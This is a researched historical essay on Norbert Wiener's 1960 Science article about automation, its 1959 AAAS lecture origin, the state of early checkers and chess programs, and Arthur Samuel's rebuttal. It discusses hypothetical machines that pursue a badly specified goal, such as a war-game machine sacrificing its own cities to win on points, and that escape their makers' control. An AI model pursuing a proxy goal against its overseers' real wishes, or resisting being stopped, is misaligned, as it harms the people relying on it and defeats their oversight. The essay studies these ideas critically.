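# Norbert Wiener's 1960 Science article on automation and the 1959 lecture behind it

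## Was the article first a lecture, and how do we know?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. On 6 May 1960, *Science* published his *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The four-page article covers machines that learn from experience and the danger of giving them a goal that only resembles what their owners want. Writers on artificial intelligence still quote its warning about the purpose put into a machine.

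The article began as a lecture. According to a note on its first page, Wiener adapted it from a talk he gave on 27 December 1959 to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), at the association's meeting in Chicago. A typescript in a Los Angeles library has the same date, committee and city in its heading. Together, the note and the typescript make it very likely that the lecture took place as *Science* reported. It is much less clear how closely the printed text follows the talk, and popular accounts tend to overlook the difference between the two.

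### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener's father, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, taught him at home for most of his childhood. Wiener entered Tufts College at 11, took a Harvard doctorate at 18 and started at MIT as a mathematics instructor in 1919, according to the chronology in MIT Libraries' *Norbert Wiener papers*, a description of his archive. During the Second World War he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum traces cybernetics to that work and defines the field as the science of information feedback systems.

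Feedback means that a device measures the result of its action, compares it with the result wanted, and corrects its next action. A thermostat does this with a room's temperature. A person reaching for a glass does it too, with eyes and muscles, which is why Wiener thought one theory could cover both animals and machines. He named the theory cybernetics, from a Greek word for steersman, as Time's *In Man's Image* explained in a review of his book *Cybernetics* (1948).

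The book was unexpectedly popular despite its difficult mathematics, and strangers wrote to Wiener about it for years. By then he was refusing any work that the military might use and had begun writing for the general public about what scientists owed to society, so a committee on science and human welfare had good reason to want him as a speaker.

### The committee

The AAAS, founded in 1848, is a federation of scientific societies that publishes *Science*. In the 1950s it was becoming uneasy about its distance from politics. At its 1955 meeting, its council set up a five-member interim committee under the biochemist Ward Pigman to study how science related to social forces. Physics Today's *The Social Aspects of Science* (1957) reported that the committee wanted scientific bodies to reconsider their "isolationist" habits and take part in democratic debate.

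The committee that Wiener addressed was created three years after Pigman's. Frankel, in the encyclopedia entry *American Association for the Advancement of Science* (updated 2018), writes that the AAAS board created the Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare in 1958, after a decade of growing government secrecy, quarrels over nuclear weapons and anti-communist pressure on dissenters. Its job was to recommend how the association should respond to social issues. The committee's 1960 report in *Science*, "Science and Human Welfare", argued that scientists have "an obligation to call to public attention those issues of public policy" that involve science, and that the public needed facts and estimates of the alternatives before it could take part in decisions. Wiener's subject suited this aim well, because he complained in the article that the public had formed its attitude to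 machines without understanding how modern ones worked.

### The evidence for the lecture

The note in *Science* is good evidence even on its own. The AAAS ran the meeting and published the journal, and it printed the note just over four months after the event. The association is unlikely to have been wrong about whether Wiener had spoken to one of its own committees.

Other publications of the time confirm the meeting. The American Institute of Physics' magazine *Physics Today* (November 1959) announced that the AAAS would meet in Chicago from 26 to 31 December, with headquarters at the Hotel Morrison and some sessions in three other hotels. Science News' *AAAS Science Meetings in Chicago Dec. 26-31* (1959) gave the same dates. The date given for Wiener's lecture, Sunday 27 December, was therefore the second day of the meeting.

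None of these notices names his talk. The *Physics Today* notice mentions a symposium on mathematical education on the 27th and a session of invited papers on computing machines, but not Wiener or the committee. The abstract of BusinessWeek's *Scientists Strut Their Stuff* (1960), a 9 January report on the meeting, mentions lung cancer research and three speakers other than Wiener. The contents page of Science (1960) for 8 January lists research awards presented in Chicago but nothing by or about Wiener.

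The lack of any mention of the talk in these notices is only weak evidence against it. *Physics Today* was choosing sessions for physicists from a six-day programme, and *BusinessWeek* had room for only a handful of papers. The notices support the claim that the meeting took place, but other evidence is needed for the talk itself.

The better corroboration is a 14-leaf paper by Wiener, *On the Technical Development of Automatization and Some of its Moral Consequences* (1959), in the special collections of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The heading above the title identifies it as a paper for the committee's symposium "Science and our Future", at the AAAS annual meeting in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The note in *Science* includes neither the title nor the name of the symposium, so nobody can have copied the heading from there.

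The word "delivered" in the *Science* note is evidence that Wiener gave the lecture, and nothing in either record suggests that he didn't. The heading alone would be weaker evidence, because a speaker might type such a heading in advance, and it would then prove only that Wiener intended to speak.

### What "adapted from" leaves open

A text of the lecture survives under a different title. The catalogue entry does not show whether it is the script Wiener brought to the lecture, a copy for distribution or a clean version made afterwards. None of these would show what he added or skipped while speaking. Wiener taught summer courses at UCLA in 1959, 1961 and 1963, which may be how the paper got there.

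The lecture paper may have been about as long as the article. SNAC, a shared catalogue of archival collections, lists its leaves as 28 centimetres high, the height of ordinary American typing paper. Its fourteen leaves would hold about 3,500 to 4,000 words if double-spaced, and the article has roughly 3,500. If Wiener typed it that way, he did not cut or add very much for print, though he could still have rewritten a good deal of it.

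The title changed between the lecture and the article. Wiener's word in 1959 was "automatization", which also occurs three times in the body of the article. "Automation" appears only in the printed title, so it looks like a late change, perhaps made by an editor.

Other traces of both the lecture and the article remain in the printed text. Wiener promises to return to a point "later in this article", which he cannot have said aloud. Near the end, he calls the development of science "our main subject of inquiry". That is a strange description of an article about automation, most of which concerns game-playing machines and the control of machines in general, but it makes better sense in a talk at a symposium called "Science and our Future". The phrase may therefore be left over from the Chicago lecture, and the closing passage on the individual scientist's responsibilities, which can read like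 an appendix in print, may have connected the talk to the symposium.

The opening words are less useful as a clue, because the figure Wiener gives there fits neither the lecture nor the article and so doesn't show which he wrote them for. He places the publication of *Cybernetics* "some 13 years ago", but the book came out in 1948, about eleven years before the December 1959 lecture and at most twelve before the May 1960 article. He repeats the figure at the end of the paragraph, so a single misprint is unlikely. Perhaps he was counting from the time he wrote the book, though the sentence is about its publication.

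We could learn more about this from a recording than from the typescript. The Wiener papers at MIT include nine audio tapes of colloquiums and lectures, which came from his widow, Margaret, in 1971. MIT Libraries does not identify the lectures in its general description of the collection, and its chronology for 1959 lists a novel, a new professorial title and a summer course at UCLA, but no trip to Chicago. One of the tapes might contain the lecture, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

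### How retellings merge the speech and the article

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, published an account of Wiener as an early prophet of dangerous AI, which Freethink reprinted as *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Both versions describe what "the speech" contained, then quote sentences that match the article. Wiener may well have spoken those sentences in Chicago, but the printed article cannot establish that he did, because it is an adaptation of the lecture.

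Some of the details are wrong for the article as well. In the retelling, Wiener began by citing Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would rule over people. The article begins with Wiener's own book and his wish to review its predictions. Butler first appears at the end of the second paragraph, as someone whose warnings the public had dismissed. In the retelling, Wiener also notes that Butler's predictions had not come true. His point in the article was that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power and were far less hazardous than machines with some capacity for thinking and communication. The article appeared in May, later than the retelling's "early 1960".

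The lecture may have opened differently, with Butler first, but the retelling shows no sign of drawing on the UCLA typescript.

Freethink also illustrates its version with newspaper clippings, including one headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". These show that Wiener's warnings reached the press. Freethink gives no date for that clipping, so we can't use it to tell whether the reporter was writing about the lecture, the article or something else Wiener had said.

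A larger confusion concerns an essay Wiener wrote ten years earlier. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Markoff (2013) tells the story in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*. The Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft, and Wiener rewrote it. The paper then asked for the first draft again to combine the two. Wiener, by then in Mexico, decided that retrieving it from his office was too much trouble and gave up on the piece. The second draft stayed in the MIT archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar working on Karl Popper, found it in December 2012. MIT has since put online an eight-page typescript, Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949), which it labels version 3.

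Pessimists Archive's account of this essay includes a warning that autonomous weapons might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. That passage comes from the 1960 article, where Wiener discusses using learning machines, which change how they choose moves in light of past games, to decide when to launch weapons in a push-button war. The phrase about points depends on his argument that nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so its makers would have to use war games, and the rules for winning the game might not match what the country wanted.

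The excerpts from the 1949 essay that the *New York Times* published with Markoff's piece contain neither the phrase nor any discussion of war games, though a similar sentence could appear elsewhere in the eight pages. The newsletter's quotation also differs from the article by a couple of small words, such as "will win" for "would win", which may reflect careless copying or another version of the passage. Still, the simplest explanation is that someone mixed up two sets of notes. The same paragraph of the retelling attributes to 1949 an example of a factory that bankrupts its owner by following orders too literally, which also closely resembles the article's example of a bottle factory instructed to maximise production.

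### Ideas older than the lecture

The mistake is easy to make because Wiener had been saying related things for more than a decade. In *Cybernetics*, he called the moral position of those who had contributed to the new science "not very comfortable". Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces the passage. In August 1950 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported his forecast of a second industrial revolution, with robot factories taking over routine production in 10 or 20 years. Afflictor has reprinted part of that report. The same year he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book that he revised in 1954. It uses fairy tales to make the point that a djinnee found in a bottle had better stay there.

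The essay of 1949 is the closest of these to the article, and the overlap is considerable:

| Idea | Before December 1959 | In the article |
|---|---|---|
| Machines carry out the request, whatever the person needed | The 1949 essay: machines will do "what we ask them to do", even where people should have asked for something else | The purpose put into the machine must be the one its users really desire |
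| Folk tales warn about badly chosen wishes | The 1949 essay has "The Monkey's Paw" and the genie; the 1950 book has the djinnee and a fisherman who asks for too much | "The Monkey's Paw" at greater length, the genie and the fisherman, and the sorcerer's apprentice |
| A machine that learns is harder to control | The 1949 essay: each degree of independence is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" | Learning machines escape the complete control of their makers |
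| Automatic factories can do harm | The 1949 essay: routine workers may not be worth hiring at any price | The bottle factory ruins its owner with unsaleable stock |

"The Monkey's Paw" is a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener used it in both 1949 and 1960 to show a wish granted to the letter with a horrible result. The last row of the table shows a change of emphasis. In 1949 Wiener warned that unemployment threatened "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", but the 1960 article does not discuss unemployment.

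The article mainly adds two things to the published parts of the essay: an argument about speed and evidence from working machines. In 1949 Wiener knew that electronic computers were fast, and he warned that learning might lead to defiance, but he had not yet combined these points to argue that a machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, when it is too late to switch it off. He also had no working example of a learning machine to cite. By the time of the Chicago lecture, IBM had a checkers program that improved with play, and in the article Wiener could report that such machines beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

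## What does the article argue, and were its facts right?

Wiener argues that machines can outdo their designers in some respects, and that this can make them dangerous as well as effective. He begins by rejecting the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. He thought this opinion gave people false comfort, because they reasoned that a machine that can't be original must stay under its maker's control, and that its maker can step in at any time.

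### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener concedes that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never explain. But the explanation might take years or even generations, and the machine may finish its task long before then. For this to happen, the machine only needs to be faster than its owner, not more intelligent. Wiener compares the owner to a driver whose car hits a wall before he reacts to what he sees.

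Most of the later argument depends on this step, which is compatible with the idea that machines only follow instructions. A program can carry out its instructions exactly and still surprise the person who wrote them if nobody worked out the consequences beforehand.

### How a game program chooses a move

Wiener uses games to show a machine doing something its maker had not planned. He first sets aside the game theory of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In a game with a complete theory, a player can follow every line of play to the end, assuming the best reply at each turn. This works for tic-tac-toe but is hopeless for checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, estimates that checkers involves perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves, which would take a machine 10<sup>21</sup> centuries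 to examine at three choices every billionth of a second.

Wiener also doubts that perfect play is the right aim against an imperfect opponent. Admiral Nelson took risks that would have been unwise against an equal, because he knew from earlier battles how inexperienced the continental navies were. A good player therefore studies past games as well as the board, and must judge how much of that history is still relevant. Wiener thinks no policy is best at all of these levels at once.

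The simplest game programs give each feature of a position a fixed weight, add up the weighted features for every legal move and play the move with the highest total. They do not use the record of past games, and an opponent soon finds them rigid. A learning machine stops from time to time to work out which weighting would have fitted its won games better than its lost ones, then plays on with the new weighting.

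Suppose a program counts only two things, pieces gained and mobility (how freely its pieces can move). Move A gains one piece and no mobility, while move B gains three units of mobility and no piece. The program starts with a weight of 4 for pieces and 1 for mobility, and after some practice it changes these to 3 and 2.

| | Pieces gained | Mobility gained | Score with weights 4 and 1 | Score with weights 3 and 2 |
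|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Move B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The program would have played A before practice and plays B afterwards. Its programmer wrote the rule for revising the weights but did not choose B, and may not have foreseen that the program would prefer it. Wiener calls this originality, both in the machine's tactics and in the weighting behind them. He admits that the list of features may be rigid, since people supply it. Samuel would deny that such a program was original.

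### From war games to slaves

Wiener next considers a machine that uses war games to learn when to launch weapons. He rules out training it on real wars because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and because weapons change so fast that the experience would be out of date.

In checkers, the programmer knows what winning means but can't predict the moves. The problem with the war machine is that it could learn its game perfectly and still do terrible harm because its makers scored the wrong thing.

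Wiener then compares machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagines a clever Greek slave who must often have run the life of his duller Roman master. He concludes that the machine takeover that Samuel Butler predicted comes nearer as machines operate at a higher level.

This looks like the weakest step in the article, because a slave has wishes of his own and Wiener gives no reason to think that a checkers program has any. A more modest version holds up. An assistant who is useful because he sees further than his master will make decisions that the master can't check, so the master loses some control whatever the assistant wants. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least", though that level would keep rising.

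### Why an off switch may not help

Wiener argues that to prevent a disaster, the owner of a machine must be able to stop it and must know when to do so. He compares an owner who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to use it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

In the old tale, the apprentice enchants a broom to carry water but has no means of stopping it. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The owner of the bottle factory is missing information instead, and is ruined before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

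The owner could have closed the factory on any day of those six months, which is a very long time for a computer. So when Wiener worries about machines that are too fast for us, he means that they act faster than their owners find out what is going on, which even a slow machine can do.

The factory also follows its instructions literally, like the magic in "The Monkey's Paw" and the other tales. It makes bottles because the owner asked for them, though he wanted profit. Wiener draws from these cases the general rule that the results will be bad if two very different agents work towards a common purpose and one has told the other only part of it.

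### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's famous warning applies to a machine that we cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started it, because its action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to step in before it is over. Anyone who uses such a machine, he writes, needs to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than "a colorful imitation of it".

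Wiener argues that when people cannot watch a machine and correct it, their protection depends entirely on stating their purpose well. Without that condition, he would be demanding that every machine have a perfect goal, which is far too strong. A badly set thermostat, for example, makes a room cold until somebody turns it up. He had also just argued that watching and correcting machines would fail more often than people assumed.

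Samuel's paper contains an example that Wiener did not use. Samuel had to tell the checkers program that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. If he reversed the sign of that one term, he writes, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving its pieces away. This example fits Wiener's warning better than the bottle factory does, because the checkers program learns. However, it doesn't meet Wiener's condition, because Samuel would have noticed the mistake within a game or two and corrected it.

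### Science as the slow partner

In the last part of the article, Wiener says that people are slow compared with machines, but an individual scientist is fast compared with science, for which 50 years are like a day in a person's life. Scientists therefore see only a small part of the process they belong to. They may believe that science serves the human ends they care about, but Wiener says they must keep re-examining this belief and can only partly do so. He concludes that we can't always assume that using our new powers faster is better.

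The parallel is looser here, because nobody gives science a purpose the way an owner programs a factory. But in both cases, it is hard to correct something when information about its effects arrives at the wrong speed.

### Was Wiener right about checkers?

The article gives no source for its claim that checkers machines clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 playing hours. It mentions IBM but not Samuel. In the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener credited the work to Samuel and Watanabe, both of IBM, and cited Samuel's paper, which had appeared five months before the Chicago lecture.

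Samuel reports that the program could learn in "8 or 10 hours" of machine-playing time to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener's figure was therefore too high, and he understated how fast the program learned. He repeated the figure in 1961, in the passages that cite Samuel's paper. It may have come from a conversation or from the paper's longer tests. Samuel describes a series of 28 games averaging 68 moves, which would have taken up to 16 hours at his usual limit of about 30 seconds a move. Wiener's argument works equally well with either figure.

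Wiener's description of how the program learned is less accurate. On each turn, Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead, and further if captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. This is von Neumann's way of reasoning, stopped early because no computer could search to the end of the game. Wiener goes too far when he writes that von Neumann's theory has no very close relation to how such machines operate. He knew the method, having sketched a chess machine of this kind himself in 1948.

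The program learned during play. At each turn it compared the score it had given the board one turn earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in its favour. It did the opposite if the new score was lower. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, and regularly swapped the least useful one for another.

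Samuel did not let the program change the term for pieces. Otherwise, he noted, the program might have made its scores agree by relying on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. In the example above, his program could not have lowered the weight for pieces from 4 to 3, but raising the weight for mobility from 1 to 2 would have been enough to make it prefer B, by 6 to 4.

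The program did not sort its old games into wins and losses to find a better weighting, as Wiener says it did, but it did use wins and losses in another way. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha kept revising its weights, while Beta held the same ones for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to keep it from staying stuck on a poor weighting. Wiener may have been simplifying this, or describing an idea of Watanabe's. Either way, the programmer did not pick the final weights, which is all that Wiener's argument needs.

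Samuel also tested a version that learned by rote, storing some 53,000 board positions with their scores. He judged that it became "a rather better-than-average novice". The version that adjusted its weights did better. It was "extremely poor" in its first seven games. Amateurs who played it later found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series people were calling it a better-than-average player.

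That is well short of mastery, and beating its programmer was a modest achievement. Wiener acknowledged a few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, that Samuel had been no expert at checkers and that Samuel beat the program again after more practice. According to Brooks's *Machine Learning Explained*, the program had beaten the Connecticut state champion by 1961. But even in his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel called it "still unable to outplay checker masters".

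The article is broadly right about the program's weak end game. After 28 games, the version that adjusted its weights had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, although it could usually win quickly when it was a piece ahead.

Samuel's experience also gives some support to the claim that understanding comes late. A programming error disabled part of the learning procedure during some of his tests. In a 1980 draft paper, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he wrote that the program had soon reached a plateau because of limitations that "only slowly became apparent". The delay did no serious harm, because he could stop the program whenever he liked and rewrite it between tests.

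### Was he right about chess?

The article says that learning machines "play a fair amateur game at chess". It is doubtful that these machines played that well or that they learned.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of early chess programs. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), his review of the field for the research institute RAND, describes three programs that existed before the Chicago lecture. The first, written at Los Alamos in 1956, played on a six-by-six board and could beat a beginner. The second, by Alex Bernstein, ran on an IBM 704 in 1957 and played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. The third, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, was announced in 1958 before it was fully debugged, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon later rated all three programs "mediocre".

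Wiener's "fair amateur game" is therefore close to the most generous description of Bernstein's program, and he applied it to chess machines in general. These machines also did not learn. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener attributed "very fair amateur chess" to machines with fixed weightings taken from chess books, and said that learning was very difficult to achieve in chess. He later called chess machines "comparatively poor things" in *God and Golem, Inc*, and said they very seldom reached the level of a competent amateur.

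Dreyfus attacked Wiener by name, but over a different claim. In 1959 Wiener had told a philosophy institute at New York University that chess machines could answer the moves of a master game with the correct textbook moves until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus blamed this claim on Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had described their unfinished program as good in the opening. Dreyfus called it a myth and said that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess".

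Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on artificial intelligence at MIT, replied in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that Dreyfus had left out Wiener's next sentence, where Wiener said that when the machines go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener had also been contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs. Papert added that, in any case, Wiener was not a leader in this kind of research.

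Papert is right that the quotation was unfair, but he gives no evidence that the chess machines of 1959 could do what Wiener said. The missing context also makes Wiener look worse on checkers. As Papert quotes him, Wiener told the philosophers that checkers programs were already recognised as better than a master until the end game, which Samuel did not claim. Wiener was more careful in *Science*, where he said only that the programs could beat the people who wrote them.

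Papert also arranged a game between Dreyfus and a newer chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which Dreyfus lost badly. His loss is not evidence about the programs Wiener had in mind some eight years earlier. Wiener's friends correctly told him that machines would play master chess in 10 to 25 years. A computer called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983.

### The argument without chess

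Most of the article holds up without the chess claim. The checkers program is enough to show that a machine can beat its programmer with moves he did not choose. The points about late understanding and missing information do not depend on how well a machine plays. Neither does the warning about purposes, since a weak machine can also pursue a bad goal. The closing remarks on science do not involve game programs.

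If no machine had yet learned to play decent chess, there was little evidence that learning machines were ready for anything harder than checkers. Samuel had picked checkers partly because its rules and goal are definite, and he noted that many economic problems lack definite rules. War and business are messier still, so Wiener had very little evidence for his forecast that learning machines would soon help to run wars.

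The article's evidence has a more serious gap, which better chess programs would not have filled. Wiener's warning about purposes applies to machines that nobody can stop in time, and a game program is about as easy to stop as a machine can be. He supported that part of the argument only with a fable and two hypothetical cases, a factory and a war.

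## What did Arthur Samuel object to, and does his objection succeed?

Arthur Samuel (1901–1990) was the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program that provided Wiener's best evidence. His reply to Wiener appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after the article. He reused Wiener's title and added "A Refutation".

Samuel worked at IBM, which sold computers and so had a commercial interest in a calm public. Pessimists Archive presents his exchange with Wiener as one between a conscientious scientist and a corporate one. IBM's interest is a reason to read Samuel carefully, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. He still held much the same opinion in 1981, long after he had left the company.

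### The argument

The best-known part of the reply is a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints with several cuts. It makes five claims:

1. A machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic and has no will.
2. Apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".
3. A machine may seem to have intentions, but these are the ones its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.
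4. A machine can do none of this until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
5. Anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

One of the cuts removes a jab at Wiener, the words "Wiener to the contrary", which appear in the Pessimists Archive version just before the claim that nothing comes out. Wiener had begun his article by rejecting that saying. Samuel also put the word "intentions" in quotation marks, probably because Wiener had written that designers can lose track of the "real tactical intentions" behind a machine's operations.

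The checkers program illustrates what Samuel meant by a subsidiary intention. Suppose that after some practice the program gives more weight to the centre of the board and plays as though it intended to hold the centre. Samuel never told it to do that, but he told it to win, put control of the centre on its list of features, and wrote the rule for changing the weights. On his account, the apparent intention comes entirely from him.

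The dispute mixes three questions that can have different answers: whether a machine can have a will, whether it can be original, and whether it can do harm that its makers did not foresee. A bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will or being original, and a brilliant move in checkers harms nobody.

### Can a machine have a will?

Samuel's objection is well supported for the machines of 1960. Nobody had evidence that his program wanted to win, and he could explain all of its behavior without assuming that it did.

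His fifth claim goes further, because it rules out a will in any machine. Samuel says that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion, but he leaves out a third possibility. Many philosophers think that human will is real and is produced by a brain that obeys physical laws. On that view, a machine organised in the right way might have a will too. This doesn't show that any machine has one, only that Samuel's argument doesn't settle the matter.

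Wiener would probably have resisted the choice as well. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that the checkers program's way of learning was "no different in principle" from that of a person learning the game. He thought that a human player's range of policies is also limited, by intelligence and imagination, and that these limits were not essentially different from the machine's. But this is a claim about learning, and a machine might learn as people do without wanting anything.

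### Can it be original?

The saying that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in can mean that the program and its data determine everything the machine does. That was true of a computer in 1960, malfunctions aside. But the saying can also mean that the programmer already knew what the machine would do, which was false of Samuel's own program.

Geometry has the same ambiguity. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so in one sense whoever wrote the axioms also supplied the theorems. We still credit the people who discover theorems later, because a theorem can follow from the axioms without being known to the person who wrote them.

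Wiener gave much the same answer in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface he dated August 1963. He directly addresses the objection that a designer has built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He replies that this is true in one sense, but that the designer need not have foreseen all of the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argues, he would have had no trouble beating his own program, but for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. The book cites Samuel's 1959 paper but does not mention his refutation. Wiener may have answered him by name elsewhere, perhaps in a letter.

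Samuel's losses to his program show that he couldn't predict its particular moves well enough to beat it, which is enough to refute the claim that he knew what would come out. They don't prove that the program's habits surprised him. A person can know every rule a program follows and still lose to it, because the program works through more positions than a person can in the time allowed.

Wiener makes a better point a page earlier, that a learning machine absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponents. People other than the programmer therefore put in some of what comes out of the machine, and they may have no idea what they taught it. Samuel could correctly reply that he wrote the rules for learning from opponents, but knowing those rules would not tell him what the program had learned.

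Whether to call the result "original" is partly a choice of words. Samuel wanted to keep the credit with the programmer, while Wiener used the word for behaviour that the programmer had not worked out, so they could have agreed on every fact about the checkers program and still disagreed about whether the result was original.

### Can it do harm that nobody foresaw?

Wiener's warning about purposes depends only on this last question. It applies even to a machine with no will or originality, provided the machine is effective and people cannot stop it in time.

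Samuel's account of derived intentions does not answer Wiener's warning. In the example of the machine that learns from war games when to launch weapons, the makers specify one aim, to win on points. The machine learns that it scores best by sacrificing its own side's cities, and it adopts that plan. By Samuel's definition, the plan is a subsidiary intention, derived from the makers' aim by rules that they wrote. The country is destroyed even though the machine has no will, has not malfunctioned, and has produced nothing that its makers did not put in.

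A machine can correctly derive a plan from a goal and still arrive at one that the people who set it would have rejected. Wiener writes in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a machine programmed for victory will pursue it even at the cost of exterminating its own side, unless its programmers include survival in the definition of victory. The programmers wanted to win and survive, but they specified only winning. Samuel's description of how machines get their intentions is consistent with this disaster.

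Samuel agreed with Wiener's warning that we should be sure of the purpose we put into a machine, and compared this to setting a thermostat. Someone who wants the house at 70 degrees in the morning should not set the thermostat to 32. Once the setting is right, though, the owner can go to sleep without worrying that a genie in the furnace will prefer another temperature. Samuel thought a computer that works faster than we do poses the same problem, to the same degree, as a thermostat that works while we sleep.

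This is Samuel's best answer, because it shows the two men's real disagreement, which was over how hard it is to say what we want. Samuel thought it took only ordinary care. But a thermostat controls one quantity, and its owner knows what 70 degrees feels like. The national interest has no such simple measure, so the makers of the war machine would have to turn it into a scoring rule, and they might not discover what they had left out until the machine acted on the rule.

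Wiener developed this side of the argument in *God and Golem, Inc*. People usually reach their goals by looking some way ahead and correcting themselves as difficulties arise. Wiener says that anyone who hands the whole process to a machine has to foresee every step. He would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over before the car hit a tree.

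Wiener did not think fail-safe design would be enough either. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, because they already know that pumps explode. The method does very little against a danger nobody has recognised. He also thought that vague purposes had done little harm in the past because machines were too weak to carry them very far. If he was right, the thermostat is a poor guide to more powerful machines, since it is safe partly because it can do so little.

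Later writers have made the same case without appealing to a machine's will. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a catastrophe needs only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences perfectly. On this view, the machine need not become conscious and invent its own objectives. Russell proposes designing machines that remain uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential and easier to control. A thermostat designed this way would treat its setting as evidence of what the owner wants, and might check with the owner before letting the pipes freeze.

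Samuel's account does have one moral advantage. If a machine's intentions come from people, then people can't blame the machine for what it does. Wiener also cared about this, and in *God and Golem, Inc* he attacks "gadget worshipers", whose motives include avoiding personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device. He predicted that the official who pushed the button in an atomic war would ease his conscience in this way. The two men could have agreed that the official was responsible. But people can be responsible for a disaster they didn't intend, and only careful work beforehand can prevent such a disaster.

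### Why Samuel read the article as he did

Even if Wiener's warning about purposes doesn't need a machine with a will, Samuel had some reason to object to that idea, because several passages in Wiener's article suggest a struggle between people and machines.

Wiener writes that learning machines "most definitely" escape from completely effective control, and he repeats Butler's forecast that machines would come to dominate us. He also describes people and machines as "two agencies essentially foreign to each other". A reader can take some of this mildly. Losing completely effective control, for instance, is much less than losing all control. But his comparison of machines to clever slaves is hard to read without imagining machines with aims of their own.

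Even Samuel's remark about genies has some basis. Wiener lists the tale of the fisherman and the genie among stories in which magic is literal-minded. It doesn't belong there, because the genie has vowed to kill whoever frees him. The danger comes from the genie's malice, not from a badly worded wish. The stories of the enchanted broom and the monkey's paw suit Wiener's purpose much better, because neither involves malice toward the owner.

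Samuel's objection succeeds against Wiener's talk of machine dominance, at least as the article presents it, because Wiener gave no reason to expect a machine to develop wishes that conflict with ours. Wiener's warning about the purposes we give machines still holds, since it applies equally to a perfectly obedient machine.

Wiener had drawn this distinction himself some years before. In a paper on the future of automatic machinery, he wrote that the dangers of the machine were those of giving physical form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", "not those of an independent will". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted the passage to explain what he called Wiener's "complacency" at the time. If Wiener had repeated the passage in *Science*, Samuel would have had much less to refute.

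### Samuel's later verdicts

Samuel had not softened his view two years after the refutation, when he called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). He wrote the paper for the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*, whose readers were likely to be interested in jobs. He described artificial intelligence as an attempt to find ways for machines to solve problems that seem to require human intelligence, and concluded that the field promises to reduce technological unemployment rather than add to it.

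Wiener disagreed about that as well. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that unemployment from automatization was no longer conjectural and had become a "very vital difficulty" of modern society. Their dispute about jobs has little to do with the warning in *Science*, because a machine could create plenty of work and still have the wrong goal.

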